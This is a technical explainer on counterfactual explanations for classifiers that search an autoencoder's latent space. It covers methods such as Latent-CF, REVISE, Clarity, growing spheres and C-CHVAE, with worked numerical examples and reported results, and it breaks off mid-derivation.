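# Searching an Autoencoder's Latent Space for Counterfactual Explanations of Tabular Data, Images and Time Series

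## Counterfactual explanations and autoencoders

A counterfactual explanation describes how an input to a classifier would have to differ for the classifier to make a different decision. In the usual example, a bank's model refuses a loan to an applicant who earns £30,000 a year, and the applicant asks what would have changed the decision. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017), in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box*, proposed replying simply that the bank would have made the loan at an income of £45,000. This gives the applicant a reason for the refusal, possible grounds for contesting it, and a target for next time, without revealing the model's internal workings.

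The same question applies to an image (what would have to look different for a classifier to label this 4 a 9?) or a recording of a heartbeat. One family of methods looks for the answer with an autoencoder, a pair of neural networks in which one compresses an input into a short vector of numbers and the other expands such vectors back into inputs. These methods search among the short vectors and expand the one they choose. They search the vectors because of what tends to happen when a method searches among the inputs themselves.

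### Counterfactuals as an optimisation problem

Let f be the classifier, x the input and x' the counterfactual, and let f(x) stand for the classifier's output, for example a credit score or the probability of default. Wachter and colleagues pick a target output y' and look for the x' that minimises

λ · (f(x') − y')² + d(x, x')

The squared term is a prediction loss, which is zero when the output equals the target y'. The function d measures the distance between x and x'. The number λ weights the prediction loss relative to this distance. If λ is too small, the best solution leaves x almost unchanged and misses the target. The procedure therefore solves the problem for one value of λ, then raises λ and solves it again until the output is close enough to y'. The classifier's weights stay fixed throughout. Because an optimiser can get stuck in a poor local solution, the procedure runs it from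 several random starting points and keeps the best result. The other results can serve as alternative explanations.

For d they suggest a weighted sum of absolute differences over the features k:

d(x, x') = Σₖ |xₖ − x'ₖ| / MADₖ

Here MADₖ, the median absolute deviation, is the typical amount by which feature k differs from its median in the data. Dividing by it puts features such as income in pounds and age in years on a comparable scale. Summing absolute rather than squared differences favours solutions in which most features do not change at all.

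The choice of distance affects which counterfactual the search finds. Wachter and colleagues trained a small network to predict law students' first-year grades from race, earlier grade-point average and entrance exam score, then searched for changes that would bring a student's prediction to the average. With a plain squared distance, the search gave race, which the dataset codes as 0 or 1, values such as 0.3 and −1.0. When they forced race to be 0 or 1, the search changed the grade-point average instead, and one student with a 2.7 would have needed an 8.4. With each feature scaled by its standard deviation, the same student would have needed a 2.9 and an exam score of 34.1, up from 18.3.

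### Criteria for a good counterfactual

An x' can reach the target and stay close to x but still be useless, so researchers judge counterfactuals on several criteria. *CEL* (2026), a software library and benchmark, measures the first four in the table below. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2023), in *Ensemble of Counterfactual Explainers*, also measure the last two.

| Criterion | Meaning | Common measure |
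|---|---|---|
| Validity | The classifier gives x' the desired class | Share of inputs for which it does (the flip rate) |
| Proximity | x' is close to x | A distance over numerical features, plus a count of mismatched categories |
| Sparsity | x' changes few features, pixels or time steps | Number or fraction of features that differ |
| Plausibility | x' resembles real data | Likelihood under a model of the data, or distance to the nearest real example |
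| Actionability | x' changes only features that a person could change | Share of counterfactuals that leave features such as age and race alone |
| Diversity | Several counterfactuals for one input differ from one another | Average distance between pairs |

The names of these measures are more standard across papers than their formulas, so figures from two papers are often not comparable. For example, *CEL* measures proximity on numerical features with Euclidean distance, while *Do Metrics for Counterfactual Explanations Align with User Perception?* (2026) sums absolute differences. Measures of plausibility vary most. Besides the two in the table, the review *Unifying VXAI* (2025) lists outlier detectors and, for images, the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated images with those of real ones.

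It also matters which real data x' should resemble. Van Looveren and Klaise (2019), in *Interpretable Counterfactual Explanations Guided by Prototypes*, give the example of a house that a model values below £500,000. Adding only bedrooms may raise the valuation above that threshold. The altered house is still close to the data as a whole, since only one feature has changed, but it does not resemble the houses that are really worth more than £500,000, which also have more floor space. Sparser counterfactuals are often less plausible, and most of the methods that follow involve a trade-off between sparsity and plausibility.

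### Searching raw inputs and leaving the data manifold

With three features, a bad counterfactual is easy to spot and often easy to repair. An image has hundreds or thousands of features, and an optimiser can spread its change across them so thinly that nobody can see it. The same computation, called adversarial perturbation, is a standard way to fool image classifiers. Wachter and colleagues suggested that such images fall slightly outside the "space of real-images", and argued that it is at least as important for a counterfactual to come from a possible world as to be close to the original. They thought counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations of images until someone could characterise that space better.

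In *Latent-CF*, Balasubramanian, Sharpe and colleagues (2020) ran plain gradient descent on the pixels of images from MNIST, a standard dataset of handwritten digits in 28-by-28-pixel greyscale, to change a classifier's prediction from 4 to 9 or from 9 to 4. This altered 96.9% of the pixels, mostly by small amounts. The resulting counterfactuals are valid, but a person who studies the changed pixels learns little about what separates a 4 from a 9.

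The remedy assumes that realistic data fill only a thin region of the input space, called the data manifold. Nearly every possible arrangement of 784 grey values, for example, looks like static rather than a digit. Moving along the manifold makes a stroke thicker or closes a loop, while leaving it adds speckle. Tabular data have a manifold too, which appears as correlations between features. In a breast cancer dataset that Van Looveren and Klaise use, the mean radius of the cell nuclei normally rises when the largest radius does. *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal* (2024) points out that gradient descent on raw inputs ignores the manifold, so its result may not lie on it. *Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) found that ordinary adversarial examples do leave the manifold, whereas a search restricted to a learned approximation of it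 made recognisable edits, such as removing the tail of a handwritten character. Researchers disagree about how sharply this separates adversarial examples from explanations.

### Autoencoders and variational autoencoders

Nobody can write down the manifold of handwritten digits, so these methods learn an approximation from examples. An autoencoder consists of an encoder E, which maps an input x to a code z, and a decoder D, which maps a code back to an input. Bank, Koenigstein and Giryes (2020), in *Autoencoders*, state the training problem: choose E and D together so as to minimise, on average over the data, a reconstruction loss that is usually

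‖x − D(E(x))‖²

Training an autoencoder requires no class labels, but the two networks need a constraint, because otherwise they could reconstruct the input perfectly by copying it. The usual constraint is a bottleneck, a code with fewer numbers than the input, which forces the encoder to keep the information most useful for reconstruction. If both networks were linear, the result would match principal component analysis, a classical technique that fits a flat plane through the data, whereas non-linear networks can fit a curved surface.

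The bottleneck also prevents an autoencoder from reconstructing every input well. *Representation Learning* (2012) explains that an autoencoder reconstructs its training examples well and, if it generalises, other inputs like them. The gap between an input and its reconstruction is therefore a rough test of whether the input is realistic, and the decoder can produce realistic inputs from short codes.

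Neither use is guaranteed to work. Bank and colleagues note that sufficiently large networks can overfit even with a single number in the bottleneck, by giving each training example its own index. The reconstruction loss would then be very low, but a code between two indices need not decode to anything sensible. More generally, the plain loss rewards good decoding only at the codes of the training data, while a search also has to pass through the codes in between.

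The variational autoencoder (VAE), which Kingma and Welling (2013), in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes*, introduced, addresses those places. Its encoder outputs a distribution instead of a single code, usually a Gaussian with a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each coordinate. Training draws a code z = μ(x) + σ(x) · ε, where ε is standard Gaussian noise, and decodes it. In the simplest form the loss is

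c · ‖x − D(z)‖² + KL( N(μ(x), σ(x)²) ‖ N(0, I) )

The left-hand term again encourages good reconstruction, but from a noisy code, so nearby codes have to decode to similar outputs. The right-hand term is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. It compares the encoder's output with a fixed prior, a Gaussian centred on zero, and minimising it draws the codes of all inputs into one region with fewer gaps. The constant c sets the balance between the two terms. If the encoder returned the prior for every x, the divergence would be zero, but the decoder would have no information from which to reconstruct x.

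### The four-step process

With a trained autoencoder in hand, a method can look for counterfactuals among codes.

1. Encode the input to get a starting code, z0 = E(x). With a VAE, the mean μ(x) can serve as z0.
2. Search the latent space, the space of codes, for a code z' that decodes to an input of the desired class, preferably without going far from the start.
3. Decode the result, x' = D(z').
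4. Check with the classifier that f(x') is the desired class.

The classifier takes images or table rows, not codes, so the search has to decode each candidate before classifying it. The decoder D and the classifier f together form a single function, f(D(z)), which takes a code z and returns a prediction. Any search procedure that works on numeric vectors can work on this function, whatever kind of data D produces. Guidotti and Ruggieri use this composition to apply explainers built for tabular data to images and time series.

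Searching the latent space changes the earlier objective only a little. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) uses one formula for both kinds of search, with a function g that maps the space being searched to the space of inputs. The formula describes a search over raw inputs if g returns its input unchanged, and a latent search if g is the decoder D. REVISE, introduced in *Towards Realistic Individual Recourse and Actionable Explanations in Black-Box Decision Making Systems* (Joshi, Koyejo and colleagues, 2019), is a latent search of this kind. The prediction loss becomes (f(D(z)) − y')², and the optimiser adjusts the handful of numbers in z instead of every pixel.

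The final check is useful even though many searches stop only when f(D(z)) reaches the target. A method may change the decoded output afterwards, by rounding a number to the nearest category or restoring the original value of a feature that nobody can change, and this can move a counterfactual near the decision boundary back across it.

Searching in latent space makes implausible results less likely but does not rule them out. According to *Counterfactual Explanations via Riemannian Latent Space Traversal*, standard decoders do not preserve the topology of the data (the way its parts connect), so a path through the codes can still leave the manifold. The decoded starting point D(z0) also differs somewhat from x before the search begins. Because the coordinates of a code have no names, an applicant cannot interpret a change of 0.4 in the third coordinate until the decoder has turned it into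 a change of income. *What-If Explanations Over Time* (2026), a survey of methods for time series, counts this obscurity as a limitation for anyone who wants to act on the explanation.

### Autoencoders used only as a penalty

Some well-known methods involve an autoencoder without ever searching its codes. The contrastive method of Dhurandhar, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Explanations based on the Missing*, looks for the smallest addition to an input that would change its class, such as the horizontal stroke that makes a 4 into a 9. It edits the input directly, x' = x + δ, and minimises

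c · (class loss) + β‖δ‖₁ + ‖δ‖₂² + γ · ‖x' − D(E(x'))‖²

The class loss pushes x' towards any class other than the original. The two terms in δ keep the change small and sparse. The last term penalises poor reconstruction, so the autoencoder is used to measure realism and the user never sees its output. A pixel where δ is zero keeps exactly its original value, whereas a latent search gives the user D(z'), in which the decoder has redrawn every pixel.

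On MNIST, the added strokes were more pronounced with the penalty than without it, though the evidence is a visual comparison of example digits. Dhurandhar and colleagues left the autoencoder out of their two other experiments. They had brain scans from only 293 people, which were too few to train one, and any permitted combination of values in their company invoices already seemed reasonable.

Van Looveren and Klaise showed that the penalty can fail to produce a convincing digit of the new class. In one of their examples, the method altered a 5 until the classifier labelled it a 3, but it still looked like a 5 to a human, and so did the autoencoder's reconstruction. The penalty only measures whether x' looks like some digit, which a slightly altered 5 does. Their prototype method adds a term for the new class. For each class other than the original, it encodes the training examples that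 the classifier assigns to that class and averages the codes nearest to E(x) into a prototype. The search still edits pixels, but the new term penalises the distance between E(x') and the prototype closest to E(x).

They generated 1,500 MNIST counterfactuals with each version of the objective and scored them by dividing the reconstruction error of an autoencoder trained only on the new class by that of one trained only on the original class. A lower ratio is better. Without any autoencoder term, the ratio averaged 1.56 and the search took 5,158 gradient steps. The reconstruction penalty reduced these figures to 1.36 and 2,380, and using the prototype term instead reduced them to 1.16 and 835. With the prototype term, they could also drop the class loss, which gave a ratio of 1.10. This avoids many queries when the classifier is a black box, meaning that its internals are unknown or unreadable,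 because estimating its gradient on a 28 by 28 image takes 1,568 queries per step.

The ratio is computed with autoencoders, so it may favour methods that use one during the search. The version with no autoencoder term produced the sparsest counterfactuals, and in the examples shown these were also hard to recognise as the new digit.

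## Searching the latent space by gradient descent

When the classifier f and the decoder D are both neural networks, f(D(z)) has a gradient with respect to the code z. The simplest search follows this gradient until the prediction changes. Balasubramanian and colleagues built Latent-CF to do this using only a plain autoencoder and a loss with one term, so that any improvement over searching the raw features comes from searching the latent space instead.

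### Latent-CF line by line

The user supplies the input x, the classifier f, the encoder, the decoder and a loss function L, and sets a target probability p and a tolerance. With p = 0.5, the target is the decision boundary.

1. Encode the input: z = E(x).
2. Decode the code, classify the result and compute the loss L(p, f(D(z))), for example (f(D(z)) − p)².
3. If the loss is above the tolerance, move the code a short way against the gradient, z ← z − η∇L, and return to line 2. The number η is the step size.
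4. Otherwise stop and return x' = D(z).

The gradient in line 3 comes from the chain rule. For the squared loss it is

∇L = 2 · (f(D(z)) − p) · J(z)ᵀ ∇f

Here ∇f describes how the prediction changes with each feature of the decoded input, and J(z), the matrix of the decoder's derivatives, describes how each feature changes with the code. Their product removes any pixel change that the decoder cannot produce, so the search cannot add arbitrary speckle to an image the way descent on pixels does.

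The loss does not depend on x, so the counterfactual stays near the input only because the search starts at E(x) and stops as soon as it reaches the target. Plain gradient descent also treats steps of equal length in z as equal changes, although some may change the decoded output far more than others. Riemannian variants of the search correct for this.

### A worked search

Suppose the inputs have two features and the code is a single number. The encoder projects the input onto the direction (0.6, 0.8), and the decoder returns D(z) = z(0.6, 0.8), so every decoded point lies on one line. The classifier is

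f(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(x₁ + x₂ − 2.1)))

The input x = (2, 1) has the code z0 = 0.6 · 2 + 0.8 · 1 = 2. Along the line, x₁ + x₂ equals 1.4z, so the prediction is 0.5 at z = 1.5, where 1.4z = 2.1.

At z0 the prediction is 0.668. The gradient of the squared loss is 2 · (0.668 − 0.5) · 0.668 · 0.332 · 1.4, or about 0.104. A step size of 2 therefore lowers the code by 0.209, to 1.79. The search continues as follows.

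| Step | z | D(z) | f(D(z)) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | (1.20, 1.60) | 0.668 |
| 1 | 1.79 | (1.07, 1.43) | 0.601 |
| 2 | 1.66 | (0.99, 1.32) | 0.554 |
| 3 | 1.58 | (0.95, 1.26) | 0.528 |
| 4 | 1.54 | (0.92, 1.23) | 0.514 |
| 5 | 1.52 | (0.91, 1.22) | 0.507 |
| Limit | 1.50 | (0.90, 1.20) | 0.500 |

Each step roughly halves the remaining distance to z' = 1.5, which decodes to (0.9, 1.2). Descent on the features themselves would lower both equally and end at (1.55, 0.55), which is closer to x but almost as far off the line as x was. The latent search returns a point on the line, but that point is farther from x, partly because decoding z0 without any search already gives (1.2, 1.6).

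With a tolerance of 0.0001, the search stops after step 5, when the prediction is 0.507. The prediction is still on the original side of the boundary, so the classifier has not changed its decision. A user who needs a valid counterfactual has to set a target past the boundary, such as 0.4, which leads to z' = 1.21.

The step size η also matters. With η = 0.1, the same search takes more than a hundred steps. With η = 10, z overshoots and then jumps back and forth between about 0.9 and 2.1 without settling.

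### REVISE and the input-distance term

REVISE, which Joshi and colleagues published a year before Latent-CF, runs nearly the same loop with a VAE and a second loss term. It minimises

ℓ(f(D(z)), y') + λ · d(x, D(z))

where ℓ is a classification loss such as cross-entropy and y' is the desired class. The search starts from the encoded input, takes gradient steps and stops when the class flips. Here λ multiplies the distance, whereas in the objective of Wachter and colleagues it multiplied the prediction loss. Joshi and colleagues choose it by cross-validation.

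The distance compares decoded features with the original ones. Unlike a distance between codes, it lets the user decide what counts as a small change, for instance by giving more weight to features that are hard to alter.

In the worked example, the squared distance between x and D(z) is 1 + (z − 2)², which pulls the code back towards its starting point but never falls below 1. The sum of absolute differences is instead smallest at z = 1.25, where the decoded point is (0.75, 1) and the second feature has its original value again. An absolute distance can therefore make the result sparser, but only where the decoder can restore a feature.

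The distance term can also make the search fail. In the example, with cross-entropy and the squared distance, the search stops before it reaches the boundary for any λ above 0.7. At λ = 1 it stops near z = 1.62, where the prediction is 0.54 and the class has not changed.

The term has no obvious benefit in Joshi and colleagues' own figures. On a dataset of credit card clients, they varied λ from 0.00001 to 10 with a linear classifier. The average input distance stayed between 3,607.4 and 3,607.9, and the median number of changed features stayed at nine. The average move in latent space grew from 0.007 to 0.48, although a heavier penalty should discourage moves. The pattern was the same with a neural-network classifier. Since the code hardly moved at small λ, most of the input distance probably came from encoding and decoding.

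Their examples are better evidence for the latent search as a whole. The classifier predicted that one client, whose last payment was 80, would default. An earlier method for linear classifiers, by Ustun and colleagues, raised this payment to 6,010 and changed the client's marital status. REVISE spread its changes over seven features and cut the months overdue from 12 to about 1. With a neural-network classifier, however, REVISE set the most recent bill to 2,060 and the largest bill over six months to 1,549, a contradiction that Joshi and colleagues acknowledge. The VAE had learned that the two features are correlated, but the search doesn't enforce the rule that the largest bill must be at least as large as the most recent one.

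### Latent-CF on digits and loans

Balasubramanian and colleagues compared Latent-CF with searches in feature space on two tasks. On MNIST they trained a classifier to separate fours from nines and generated counterfactuals of the opposite class. On loans from Lending Club, an online lender, they trained a classifier to predict whether a borrower would repay, then explained 1,000 cases in which it predicted default. The loan data had six features: debt-to-income ratio, loan amount, interest rate, annual income, FICO credit score and loan term.

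The simplest baseline was gradient descent on the features. A second version clipped the values after each step to keep them near the range of the data, and a third used the median-scaled distance of Wachter and colleagues. The last baseline was the prototype method of Van Looveren and Klaise. All the searches had a target probability of 0.5. Lower is better for every measure in the table except the density score, for which higher is better.

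| Method | Digits: density | Digits: pixels changed | Digits: seconds | Loans: density | Loans: features changed | Loans: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature descent | 0.1048 | 96.9% | 0.32 | 0.0387 | 83.3% | 0.72 |
| Feature descent, clipped | 0.1121 | 60.0% | 0.39 | 0.0387 | 83.3% | 0.74 |
| Feature descent, scaled distance | 0.1314 | 46.5% | 0.41 | 0.0387 | 83.3% | 1.09 |
| Prototype | 0.1294 | 15.5% | 7.30 | 0.0407 | 74.0% | 2.57 |
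| Latent-CF, plain autoencoder | 0.1326 | 29.7% | 1.38 | 0.0431 | 83.3% | 0.21 |
| Latent-CF, VAE | 0.1332 | 29.4% | 1.30 | 0.0405 | 83.3% | 0.25 |

On digits, Latent-CF took about four times as long as plain feature descent but changed less than a third as many pixels, mainly because an autoencoder rarely alters the black border. The prototype method changed even fewer pixels but took more than five times as long as Latent-CF, partly because its implementation lacked the exact gradients that Latent-CF got from automatic differentiation. On loans, Latent-CF was the fastest method. With only six features, there are few ways to fool the classifier with tiny changes, so feature descent lost the speed advantage it had on images.

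The density scores are less convincing. Latent-CF came first on both tasks, but on digits it beat feature descent with the scaled distance by less than 0.002, and on loans the VAE version scored slightly below the prototype method.

The score is also a weak test of plausibility. Balasubramanian and colleagues estimated how common each value of each feature is in the target class, then averaged these estimates over the counterfactual's values. Because the score treats each feature separately, it cannot detect an implausible combination of common values, and so misses the correlations that a search along the manifold is supposed to preserve. An image built by taking each pixel from a different real nine would look like noise but score about as well as a real nine. In the worked example, suppose the data fill the line from z = 0 to z = 3. The point (1.8, 0) has an ordinary value for each feature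 but lies far from every real example. On loans, the score also leaves out the loan term, because that feature is categorical.

Feature descent nearly always cut the loan amount and raised income, by averages of 37% and 58%. Latent-CF changed the loan amount by 26% on average, but it raised the amount for some borrowers and lowered it for others, so the net change was only 4%. For one borrower with a 94.6% predicted chance of default, feature descent raised annual income from $51,000 to $79,500. Latent-CF left that borrower's income almost unchanged at $52,300, but cut the loan from $22,000 to $12,600 and raised the credit score from 589 to 656.

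Balasubramanian and colleagues see this variety as a sign that the latent search adapts to each borrower, but some of it may be reconstruction error. Latent-CF raised the same borrower's interest rate from 9.2% to 11.3%, and the VAE version increased the debt-to-income ratio by 16% on average. Both changes would normally make default more likely. Neither version ever changed the loan term, and feature descent didn't either.

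The VAE brought little benefit. It was marginally better than the plain autoencoder on all three measures for digits, but worse on density and time for loans. A VAE leaves fewer gaps between codes, which should help most when a search moves far from the codes of real data. These searches stopped at the first boundary they reached, between two similar digits or within six-feature data, so they may not have crossed many gaps.

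### Plateaus and local minima

The classifier in the worked example changes its prediction gradually, whereas image classifiers tend to be confident almost everywhere. We can imitate such a classifier by multiplying x₁ + x₂ − 2.1 by ten in the formula for f. The boundary stays at z = 1.5, but the prediction at z0 rises from 0.67 to 0.999, and the gradient there nearly vanishes. With the same step size of 2, the first step moves the code by only 0.025. The steps lengthen as the code nears the boundary, and the fifth moves it past the boundary, from 1.74 to 0.90. There the prediction is almost 0, the gradient is again nearly zero, and the next step is 0.006. A step size small enough to avoid overshooting the boundary would make the search far too slow where the gradient is nearly zero.

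Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues (2022), in *Clarity*, traced REVISE's difficulties on MNIST to such plateaus. They used a 16-number code and searched until the classifier gave the new class a probability of 0.99. The search converged only with a very small distance weight, λ = 0.001. Even then some results were poor. REVISE turned one 5 into a symbol that resembled no digit, though the classifier labelled it a 1 with at least 99% confidence.

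To find out why, they drew a straight line between the codes of two digits, decoded points along it and plotted the probability of the second digit for each of 50 classifiers they had trained on images. The probability stayed near 0, rose steeply and then stayed near 1, with several local peaks on the way. In their explanation, almost no training images lie between two classes, so a classifier can switch abruptly there. The VAE then uses most of its latent space for realistic images and compresses the empty region into a thin layer, which makes the switch even more abrupt in latent space.

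As a result, a search can stall at a local peak of the probability, which is a local minimum of the loss. One attempt to turn a 3 into an 8 spent more than 200 steps at such a peak and ended with an unrealistic image. A search that crosses the thin layer reaches a probability of 0.99 almost at once and stops before the image has become a good example of the new class.

Theobald and colleagues averaged the predictions of 50 classifiers to smooth the curve, but the images improved only marginally, if at all. The classifiers all switch their predictions within the same thin layer, so the average is smooth only there.

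They had more success training the classifiers on the codes. Their method, Clarity, minimises the average loss of an ensemble of such classifiers plus a distance between codes. The classifiers' probability curves rose smoothly, without local peaks, and the ensemble reduced the remaining differences between classifiers. Because Clarity decodes only the final result rather than every step of the search, it was about ten times faster than REVISE.

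The drawback is that Clarity can explain only its own classifier, not one that already exists. Its classifier was also less accurate on MNIST, at 96% against about 99% for the image classifiers. A later version, *Clarity* (Theobald, Pennerath and colleagues, 2024), narrowed the gap to 98% against 99%. The evidence that Clarity's counterfactuals look better consists of example images, and in the later version the researchers chose λ for every method by eye. When the task was to change hair colour in photographs of faces, the ensemble version of REVISE sometimes also changed a person's apparent gender or added makeup, and Clarity did so less often.

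Other remedies leave the classifier unchanged. *Play Like Champions* (2026), which searches for changes that would turn a loss against a given opponent into a win, adds momentum to the updates. Each step then keeps part of the previous one, which can carry the code across a flat region or out of a shallow minimum. A density term also steers the code towards well-populated parts of the latent space.

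### Stopping at the boundary or beyond it

Latent-CF aims for a probability of 0.5, REVISE stops as soon as the predicted class changes, and Theobald and colleagues continue until the probability reaches 0.99. How far the search must move to reach a given probability depends on the classifier. In the worked example, a 99% probability of the new class requires z = −1.78 with the original classifier, which would make both features negative. With the ten-times-steeper version, it requires only z = 1.17. A high threshold therefore does not guarantee a typical example when the classifier is overconfident.

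Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *LeapFactual*, argue that stopping at the learned boundary is a mistake in principle, because that boundary may differ from the true one between the classes. For example, an image that has just crossed the learned boundary into the class of sixes may lack the features of a real 6. They tested the effect on photographs of ten types of galaxy. A classifier trained on a fifth of the data reached 81.1% accuracy. Accuracy fell to 79.7% when they added counterfactuals from near the classifier's boundary to the training data, labelled with their target classes, and rose to 82.4% when they added counterfactuals that went further into the target class. They made both sets with their own method rather than with gradient descent, but the comparison is relevant to any search that stops as soon as the predicted class changes.

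Going further makes the counterfactual less like the input. On a version of MNIST with measurements of each digit's shape, it increased the average relative change in a digit's area from 17% to 23%. The better stopping point depends on the purpose. A rejected applicant may want the smallest change that would reverse the decision, while someone who wants to know what the classifier recognizes as a 6 needs a clearer example.

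### REVISE as a baseline

Researchers still use REVISE as a standard baseline. Cao and colleagues ran a latent gradient search of this type on the measured digits, using the same VAE as in their own method. The search's counterfactuals received the intended class 83% of the time, compared with 99% for their method. They attribute the gap to vanishing gradients, which are more of a problem with ten classes because the path to the target may cross the regions of other digits.

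In *Tabular Diffusion Counterfactual Explanations*, Zhang, Barr and Paisley (2025) compared REVISE with feature descent and their own diffusion-based method on four tabular datasets. A diffusion model generates data by turning noise into data in many small steps. The distances in the table cover only numerical features.

| Dataset | Validity: REVISE | Validity: feature descent | Validity: diffusion | Distance: REVISE | Distance: feature descent | Distance: diffusion |
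|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lending Club | 0.99 | 0.60 | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| Give Me Some Credit | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.99 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| Adult (income) | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.94 | 0.99 | 0.27 | 0.85 |
| Law school | 0.61 | 0.58 | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.17 | 0.81 |

REVISE's counterfactuals were at least as valid as those from feature descent on all four datasets, but they were much further from the input. On three of the datasets they also scored better on the autoencoder-based ratio of Van Looveren and Klaise, so the extra distance did bring some plausibility. REVISE's counterfactuals for different Lending Club borrowers were very similar, with an average distance of 0.18 between them, compared with 0.73 for the diffusion method. As in the Latent-CF experiment, the credit score dominated the loan decisions, and all the baselines tended to ignore the loan term.

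These figures may understate what REVISE can do. Zhang and colleagues ran it with the default settings of CARLA, a library of counterfactual methods, and the experiments in *Clarity* show that results depend heavily on λ. *CEL* standardises data splits, preprocessing and classifiers to make such comparisons fairer, but its 14 methods do not include REVISE.

Other systems also use this search as a component. *Counterfactual Training* trains classifiers on counterfactuals of their own decisions and tried REVISE as one of three ways to generate them. REVISE gave smaller and more variable gains in plausibility than a method that uses no VAE. This matched the paper's expectation, because REVISE's output depends on the quality of the VAE. *On the notion of missingness for path attribution explainability methods* (2025) applies the same encode, optimise and decode loop to medical images. It searches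 for a "normal" version of a pathological image and uses it as the reference point for a different kind of explanation, which scores the importance of each pixel.

### The need for gradients

The title of the REVISE paper refers to black-box systems, but the algorithm requires a differentiable classifier and access to its gradients. A web service that returns only predictions does not provide these gradients. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, has no useful gradient because its output is constant except where it jumps.

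If the classifier is smooth but its gradient is unavailable, a search can estimate the gradient by nudging each coordinate of the code up and down and querying the classifier after each nudge. A 16-number code takes 32 queries per step, about a fiftieth of the number needed to do the same with the pixels of an MNIST image. This method doesn't help with a random forest, because a small nudge usually doesn't change the forest's output. Balasubramanian and colleagues suggested genetic algorithms or Bayesian optimisation for such cases, but left open how much quality a latent search would lose without exact gradients.

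## Searching without gradients and generating in one pass

A random forest has no useful gradient, but anyone who can query it can still try candidate inputs and see which ones change the prediction. The candidates can come from random sampling around the original input, from points on a straight line towards the other class, or from a neural network trained to propose them.

### Growing spheres

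Laugel, Lesot and colleagues designed the growing-spheres algorithm (*Inverse Classification for Comparison-based Interpretability in Machine Learning*, 2017) for a user who knows nothing about the classifier and has no data except the input x. The features must be on the same scale. The user chooses a sample size n and a radius η.

1. Draw n random points from the ball of radius η around x and classify them.
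2. If any point has a different class from x, the boundary is closer than η. Halve η and return to line 1.
3. Otherwise draw n points from the layer between η and 2η, then from the layer between 2η and 3η, and so on until some point has a different class.
4. Keep the closest such point, e.
5. Among the features in which e differs from x, restore the one that differs least. Repeat this while the class stays different, and return the last point that had the different class.

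The algorithm draws a point by picking a random direction and then a random distance between the layer's two radii. Line 5 makes the result sparser, on the assumption that the smallest changes matter least to the classifier.

Laugel and colleagues applied this to a random forest that predicted from 58 features whether an online news article would get more than 1,400 shares. For 80% of the 11,893 test articles, the explanation changed nine features or fewer, and it never changed more than 17. The forest would have classified one article as popular if the articles and keywords used in it had been more popular.

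With a classifier that separated images of eights and nines, the algorithm changed at most 62 of an image's 784 pixels, many of them where the lower loop of an 8 opens or closes. But the results were not proper digits, which is the usual weakness of searching raw inputs. In one example, a person would probably still have seen a noisy version of the original 9.

The algorithm can also require many predictions. Laugel and colleagues used n = 10,000 and η = 0.001, so reaching a boundary at a distance of 0.1 takes about 100 layers and a million predictions.

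### The latent version in C-CHVAE

Pawelczyk, Broelemann and Kasneci (2019), in *Learning Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations for Tabular Data*, moved this search into the latent space. Their method, C-CHVAE, uses a VAE that handles mixed feature types and can hold some features fixed. It draws codes from a thin shell around z0 = E(x), decodes them and classifies the results. If any decoded points have the new class, it returns the one whose code is closest to z0. Otherwise, it moves the shell outwards by a step Δr and tries again. If the codes leave the range of the training data's codes, the search stops without finding a counterfactual consistent with the data.

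Because the search measures distance between codes, the user does not have to decide how far apart two occupations are. The decoder also keeps the candidates closer to realistic data. Pawelczyk and colleagues demonstrated this with three clusters of points in a plane and a classifier that checked only whether the vertical coordinate was above 6. Growing spheres moved points from the lower right cluster straight up into an empty corner, while C-CHVAE moved most of them into populated areas.

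On two credit datasets, C-CHVAE's counterfactuals were less often outliers than those of three other methods, by up to 20 percentage points on one dataset. They were also harder to achieve, because applicants had to move further up or down the ranking on some features. The tests mainly used a logistic regression classifier, so they are better evidence that the counterfactuals are plausible than that the method works well on a random forest. Later work on tabular data, such as *TABCF* (2024), still uses C-CHVAE as a baseline.

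### Samples and latent dimension

Random sampling becomes less efficient as the code gets longer. If the decision boundary is a flat surface at distance r from z0 and the search draws codes at distance 1.25r, a draw crosses the boundary only if its direction is within about 37 degrees of the shortest route. In two dimensions, about a fifth of all directions qualify. This share falls quickly as the number of dimensions grows, because almost all directions become nearly perpendicular to the shortest route.

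| Numbers in the code | Average draws needed to cross the boundary |
|---|---|
| 2 | 5 |
| 4 | 19 |
| 8 | 210 |
| 16 | 17,000 |
| 32 | 86 million |

Each additional dimension multiplies the count by roughly 1.7, which is why sampling suits short codes. The figures differ for real boundaries, because they are curved.

In practice the search moves the shell outwards rather than making 86 million draws. A wider range of directions succeeds there, but the counterfactual it finds is more distant. With 10,000 draws per layer and a 32-number code, the search should first succeed at about 1.7 times the distance to the boundary. For growing spheres on the 784 pixels of an MNIST image, the figure is about 7.5 times. With C-CHVAE, a longer code also makes the search more likely to leave the range of the training codes and return nothing.

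### Interpolating towards the target class

A search needs far fewer candidates when the rough location of the target class is known. Barr, Harrington and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Explanations via Latent Space Projection and Interpolation*, find this location with two VAEs in a method called SharpShooter. The first VAE, trained only on the target class, turns the input into a version that resembles that class. The second, trained on both classes, encodes the input and this version, and the method tries points on the line between the two codes.

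Zhao, Broelemann and Kasneci (2023), in *Counterfactual Explanation via Search in Gaussian Mixture Distributed Latent Space*, write that SharpShooter needs less computation than gradient descent in the latent space but may not preserve features of the input that are unrelated to its class, such as the slant of a digit. They therefore split the code into two parts. One encoder produces z, which carries class information, and a second produces u, which carries everything else. The decoder reconstructs the input from both.

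They train z so that each class forms its own Gaussian cluster, with a centre μ and a covariance Σ that the model learns. The class ŷ of each training example is the one that the classifier assigns, not the true one. The encoder for z and the cluster parameters first minimise

L_cls + λ₁ · L_lkd

where L_cls = −log p(ŷ | z), averaged over the examples, penalises codes that the mixture would assign to the wrong cluster. This term alone would tolerate a code far from every centre, provided that its own centre was the nearest. The likelihood term L_lkd = −log N(z; μ_ŷ, Σ_ŷ), summed over the examples, pulls each code towards the centre of its cluster.

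The two encoders and the decoder then minimise

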